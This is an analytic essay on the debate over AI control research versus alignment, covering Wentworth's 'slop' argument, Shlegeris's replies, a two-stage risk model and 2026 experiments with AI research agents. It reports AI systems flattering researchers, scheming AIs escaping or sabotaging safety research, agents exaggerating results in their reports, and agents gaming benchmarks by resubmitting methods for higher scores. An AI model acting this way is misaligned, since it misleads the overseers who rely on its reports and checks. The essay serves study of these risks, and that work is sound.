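Wentworth assumes that superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Many researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2–20%, and he suspects they are estimating only the chance that early transformative AI schemes successfully. He finds the range sensible for that danger but thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere. Someone who expects superintelligence to be fairly safe by default can reject the argument at this point.

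Supporters of control accept much of the second premise, since they too want to use early AI for safety research. Wentworth adds that there may be more than two stages, so each generation of AI would have to help align the next, up to superintelligence. If there were four such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole sequence would have only a 41% chance of succeeding.

Slop is the main claim. In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces a proposal that looks fine. The company's alignment team has only ever worked on present-day models, and nobody can test the proposal by building a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company goes ahead, and the proposal doesn't work. Nothing in the story requires the AI to want a bad outcome. He also lists variants:

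- The company never asks its alignment team to work on the problem, or wants the team only for the sake of appearances.
- The team finds a solution, but the company implements a simplified version that fails.
- The AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas.
- Researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, and its arguments sound good but have fatal gaps.
- Researchers establish that the AI isn't scheming and take this as evidence that its proposal is right.
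- Researchers test whether the AI is really solving hard problems, but the test measures something else.

The fifth variant matters most for control, because even a perfect test for scheming couldn't tell anyone whether an honest proposal is correct.

One commenter objected that the first two variants are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix, and that the rest would undermine any safety research. Wentworth replied that deep technical understanding helps organisations. Electrical engineering is well understood, so companies can coordinate around it, regulators can write rules for it, and average engineers can work in it without fooling themselves. But he conceded that other areas of AI safety have the same problems to some extent. His essay is therefore also an argument against much of the rest of the field, so it is a weaker reason to move researchers out of AI control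 in particular.

The fourth premise describes what control researchers were doing, and it may not stay true. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in the comments that getting useful research out of scheming AIs is part of control. He and his colleagues had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is simpler. He also thought control would somewhat reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" AIs, although control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence in general.

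### Shlegeris's reply

Shlegeris called *The Case Against AI Control Research* a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, would clearly reduce the risk, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to ignore the danger. He admitted that he hadn't justified the 20% figure in detail, which would require complicated forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligences they can't control.

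A share of 20% is a weaker claim than Xu's even split, and some disagreement about the exact figure makes no practical difference. The 2025 estimate of 5 to 50 people working on control, out of about 600 technical researchers, is between 1% and 8% of the field, so someone who thought the right share was 10% would still have wanted more people to work on control.

Wentworth replied about eight months later, explaining that he had read Shlegeris's comment as accepting the limitations and simply repeating that scheming is important. He expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had found the crux of their disagreement but had never argued about it, and that he was content to leave it there.

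They did exchange a few reasons elsewhere in the comments. Shlegeris thought Wentworth's position required believing that it doesn't matter if huge numbers of AIs as clever as John von Neumann are scheming against people. Wentworth answered that this scenario may never happen. The AIs that decide the outcome could arrive first, simple oversight could keep working, the AIs might not scheme by default or might fail to cooperate with one another, or the future might be too strange for the scenario to apply. He thinks these possibilities together are far more likely than the standard scheming story.

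Shlegeris also suggested that slop is much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it are scheming too. Wentworth replied that if slop and scheming both continue at about their present levels, slop will be by far the bigger obstacle. This is probably true, but Shlegeris worries that scheming won't stay at its present level. Another commenter accepted that control might be 5 to 10 times less important than dealing with slop, but still thought that a good outcome might require both.

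### A model with two stages

One of the commenters on *The Case Against AI Control Research* liked Wentworth's model but wanted it to have numbers. Suppose that humanity first has to survive early transformative AI, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and then superintelligence, which carries a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.9%.

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the risk from early AI from 10% to 5%, and that a billion spent on alignment would cut the risk from superintelligence from 99% to 98%. The control money would raise the chance of surviving both stages to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%, while the alignment money would raise it to 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. Each investment roughly doubles the odds of surviving its own stage, from 9:1 to 19:1 for control and from 1:99 to 2:98 for alignment, so in that sense they are equally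 effective. But the alignment money raises overall survival by 0.9 percentage points, 18 times the 0.05 points from control.

The commenter still concluded that people should spend billions on both, and that the model is not a case against control research. With about 8 billion people alive, 0.05 percentage points is 4 million lives in expectation, or $250 per life saved. Alignment would save lives for about $14 each, but $250 is still a bargain compared with most of what governments and charities buy.

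This is a good answer if the money for control comes out of a much less valuable budget. It doesn't help if the money would otherwise go to alignment, because the opportunity cost is then 18 times the benefit. A researcher's time is usually more like the second case. On a fixed budget, the model supports Wentworth more strongly than the commenter suggests. If every billion dollars doubles the odds of surviving one stage, each billion should go to the stage with the worse odds, and it would take about ten billion to raise the odds of surviving superintelligence to those of surviving early AI.

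The ranking depends heavily on the 99% figure for the risk from superintelligence. Halving the risk from early AI is worth five percentage points multiplied by the chance of surviving superintelligence, so control is worth 80 times as much if the risk from superintelligence is 20% as it is if that risk is 99%. The ranking also depends on what the money for alignment achieves. Cutting the risk from 99% to 98% could mean that the money removes one percentage point of risk or that it doubles the odds of survival, and these effects would be very different if the risk were lower. The table shows how many percentage points a billion dollars adds to the chance of surviving both stages.

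| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra money | Control halves the risk from early AI | Alignment removes one point of risk | Alignment doubles the odds of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | +0.05 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 90% | 9% | +0.5 | +0.9 | +7.4 |
| 50% | 45% | +2.5 | +0.9 | +15.0 |
| 20% | 72% | +4.0 | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| 5% | 85.5% | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.2 |

If a billion dollars always removes one point of risk from superintelligence, control is the better investment whenever that risk is below 82%. If it instead doubles the odds of success, control is better only when the risk is below about 10%, which is the risk the commenter assumed for early AI. The choice therefore depends on how funding reduces the risk as well as on how large the risk is. Someone who expects a 20% risk from superintelligence would still choose alignment if they thought a billion dollars would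 double the odds of success.

Costs can also reverse the ranking. If the risk from superintelligence is 20%, spending $1 billion to double the odds of surviving it does twice as much good as spending $1 billion to halve the risk from early AI. Control is therefore the better use of money if halving the risk from early AI costs less than $500 million. If the risk from superintelligence is 99%, that threshold falls to about $56 million. Xu thought control was much more tractable than alignment, partly because people already know a lot about protecting secrets from insiders, so a large difference in cost isn't absurd.

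The model also assumes that control has no effect on the risk from superintelligence, which both sides would dispute. Supporters of control hope that people will use controlled AIs to make later systems safer. To match the billion for alignment, control would have to raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 1% to 1.9% in the commenter's version, or from 80% to about 84% if the risk is 20%. But if success with early AIs made companies overconfident and raised a 20% risk from superintelligence to about 24%, the whole benefit of control would disappear.

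### Buying time

Control could be valuable even if controlled AIs never solve alignment, because it could give people more time. A defender of control made this case in the comments on Xu's post. Control lets a company give up less by waiting, and it postpones the point at which AIs could take over. Companies would give up more by pausing just before that point than by pausing today, and more of them would have to agree, but the case for a pause might be much easier to make. Some commenters on *The Case Against AI Control Research* added that very capable AIs still under control might produce evidence that convinces people to stop racing towards superintelligence.

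Others worried that control would prevent small disasters that might have alarmed people into acting. Defenders of control answered that nobody can count on a small disaster coming before a large one, and that the same argument could be made against alignment research. They seem right, since relying on warnings means hoping that AIs will be competent enough to frighten people but unable to overpower them.

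Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was sceptical for a more practical reason. He told Xu he thought control was unlikely to gain much time while companies and governments coordinate as badly as they do now. In his view, the hard part is working out how to use controlled AIs to bring about a worldwide moratorium or make unprecedented progress on alignment. He had seen little work on either, and thought people who began thinking about control mostly came up with new commercial uses for AI.

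Companies may also use controlled AIs to build superintelligence sooner. If alignment needs another 20 years of research at today's pace and superintelligence needs another 10, then controlled AIs that make both ten times faster would cut alignment to two years and superintelligence to one, and superintelligence would still come first. Control changes the order only if it speeds up alignment more than superintelligence, or if somebody uses the AIs to arrange a pause. One commenter suggested that it might help alignment more, because scheming AIs would have more reason to sabotage safety research, and another noted that sabotage is harder to hide in research with clear measures of success. But others doubted that early AIs would want to help build a superintelligence that might destroy them too.

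AI control may now give safety researchers less extra time than it would have when this dispute took place. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. If control works over a range of abilities that companies would have taken three years to cross at the old pace, they would cross it in 18 months at the new pace, or 12 to 28 months given METR's range. Safety researchers could make up for this by using the same AIs, if those AIs are as good at safety research as they are at improving AI.

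Wei Dai doubted this in a comment on Xu's post. He expected controlled AIs to help with the parts of alignment that are easy to check, but not with the confusing parts that he thinks everything else depends on. People would then use the AIs to control more powerful ones, and so on, with each round more fragile than the last. He thought this plan was worse than finding an easy form of alignment that also won't scale, because finding one might at least teach people something about the harder problem. He added that better control makes AI more profitable, which speeds up the race.

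The defender of control replied that a great deal of useful alignment work isn't confusing in this way, and doubted that the research he favoured would be very profitable. He also proposed an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence, which was to use controlled AIs to build systems that are better than the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over decisions about what to do next. He thought it would be difficult but not impossible to reach this goal with about 95% confidence through experiments that use huge amounts of AI labour. He thought the work might cut the risk by a factor of four even without that confidence. Xu similarly proposed putting off the philosophical questions and using control to keep humanity's options open until people can answer them.

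This also answers part of Wentworth's argument, because a slightly superhuman AI should be much easier to align than a superintelligence. But somebody still has to decide whether the new systems are trustworthy, and an early AI could produce slop on that question too.

### Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Wentworth traces much of this to an older disagreement with Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, where Xu works. Christiano expects things to go well mainly because people will delegate alignment research to AIs. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to verify whether somebody has solved a problem. Wentworth disagrees, but says that if he believed this, delegating alignment to AI would make complete sense to him. Christiano had largely withdrawn from public debate by then, and at least one reader thought the description of his view was inaccurate,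 so it is safer to discuss the view without attributing it to him.

Wentworth expects AIs that do research for people to leave faults in it that those people don't notice, as manufacturers do in household goods. He bases this on the objects in his own house. He claims that if he chose one at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he hadn't noticed. For example, a desk and screen can look fine in the shop but give their owner a sore neck a few hours into the working day, and the owner may take a long time to work out the cause. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

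He thinks that people who believe otherwise have generalised from the wrong examples. Computer scientists study a class of problems called NP, roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a solution to one of these does seem easier than finding it, but only because the class excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check. Choosing the best refrigerator for somebody's long-term interests is outside the class. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help, since the buyer would have to know whether the proof's assumptions about those interests were right.

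Several readers replied that this misses the point. As they understood him, Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even when checking is hard. Someone who can't tell whether a chair will hurt their back in five years is still much better off buying one than building one. This kind of delegation works all the time and makes people far richer.

The reply is right about chairs, but someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence needs to know whether a proposal is good enough, not whether it is better than one they could have written. Suppose 5% of an AI's proposals are sound and reviewers approve 90% of those.

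| Share of unsound proposals that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% |

These figures don't depend on how long a proposal takes to review, or on how much longer it would have taken to write. Approval is worthless in the last row, and training that rewards an AI for whatever reviewers approve could push them towards that row.

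Wentworth also said he doesn't need to show that most things are hard to verify. If a system must have certain properties for people to survive it, and there is even one essential property that nobody can verify, then people can't safely outsource its alignment. This is the weakest-link structure again, and it makes his position easier to defend than the examples from his house suggest. Someone who disagrees has to argue either that people can verify every essential property or that being roughly right about some of them is enough.

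Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since made a similar argument in more detail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asks what could go wrong if AIs did alignment research in good faith, without scheming. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

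Bowkis and colleagues think two of these tasks are unavoidable. Nobody can measure directly whether a very capable AI would do something catastrophic, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results mean. They then have to combine many results into one estimate of the risk, although the results may share a hidden mistake. AI could make both tasks harder, because its errors may not resemble human ones, copies of one model may all make the same error, and training for approval removes the errors that reviewers would have noticed. In most sciences, later experiments correct earlier mistakes, but here the correction might come only after a company has deployed the AI.

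Their paper supports Wentworth's view that slop could be catastrophic without any scheming, but not his claim that slop is more likely than scheming to cause a catastrophe. They left out sabotage to keep the argument simple, and they still consider it important.

### What AI-run research looked like in 2026

By 2026, researchers could test some of this directly by giving AI agents research to do. The results varied greatly with how easy the work was to check.

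In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems with clear tests. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and making things up. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks. A separate program did the scoring and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

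For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts per problem while the humans had to submit ideas without testing them. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher, so in practice they would often get more attempts.

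In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment is a small-scale version of the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next.

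Slop does little harm when a reliable test decides what to keep, because an agent can propose a hundred bad methods as long as the test picks out the good one. Progress is then limited by the quality of the tests, which in this case humans had chosen and validated. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Someone who agrees with Wentworth could accept all these results and reply that there is no benchmark for the problem he worries about.

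Epoch AI ran a harder test that still had a numerical answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique.

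The agents' written reports claimed more than the results justified, which is close to what Wentworth means by slop. Owen and Bye could catch the exaggeration by measuring how much each technique improved a model, but there is no such measurement for checking a report on whether an approach will align a superintelligence. However, Owen and Bye compared the agents with one successful human paper, and most human attempts to invent a technique presumably fail too.

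In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing agents on the kind of work that is hard to check. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would submissions to a leading conference.

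They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken machines, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But the agents dropped the ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

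The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think this may mean that AIs are already better at judging research than at doing it, which would support Christiano's side. But the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so they may reject everything. The TASTE experiment is also a reason for caution, because models did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals.

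The two papers were poor, but they weren't the most dangerous kind of slop, because the reviewers could see that they were poor. Those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which conference reviewers usually haven't done. When one leading conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The study is also limited because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one of the tasks.

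Mathematics is the clearest contrast. Rodriguez mentions that in 2026 AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. Proof-checking programs also confirmed several AI-written proofs of famous results that year. These programs check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI's judgement or even follow its reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This is usually manageable for a conjecture that mathematicians have studied for decades, but nobody has a formal statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned.

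One reader of *The Case Against AI Control Research* asked whether AIs that were solving old puzzles in physics or biology could still be producing slop about alignment. Wentworth said he expected both at once, because AIs already did best where answers were easiest to check, and because training on human ratings teaches a model to exploit the raters' biases wherever they can't detect it. So far 2026 looks much as he predicted, but it would look the same if AIs were going to master easily checked work first and the rest a little later.

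AI agents are improving quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But most of OpenAI's examples are engineering tasks, such as monitoring training runs, at which the agents succeeded 79% of the time. These examples don't show whether the agents are getting better at judging which ideas deserve another week of work.

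Two of these experiments looked for cheating, though none was designed to find out how dangerous scheming is. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those cases, the agent had only resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Poor judgement was therefore a much more common problem than deceit in 2026, as Wentworth would expect. These results are weak evidence about how later AIs will behave, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

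The two sides are closer on what to do about slop than on how much control research the field needs. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris said he was also excited about work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, although he doesn't count it as control. Much of that problem is how to check AI output that no benchmark or proof checker can check. Someone undecided between the two positions could reasonably work on that.
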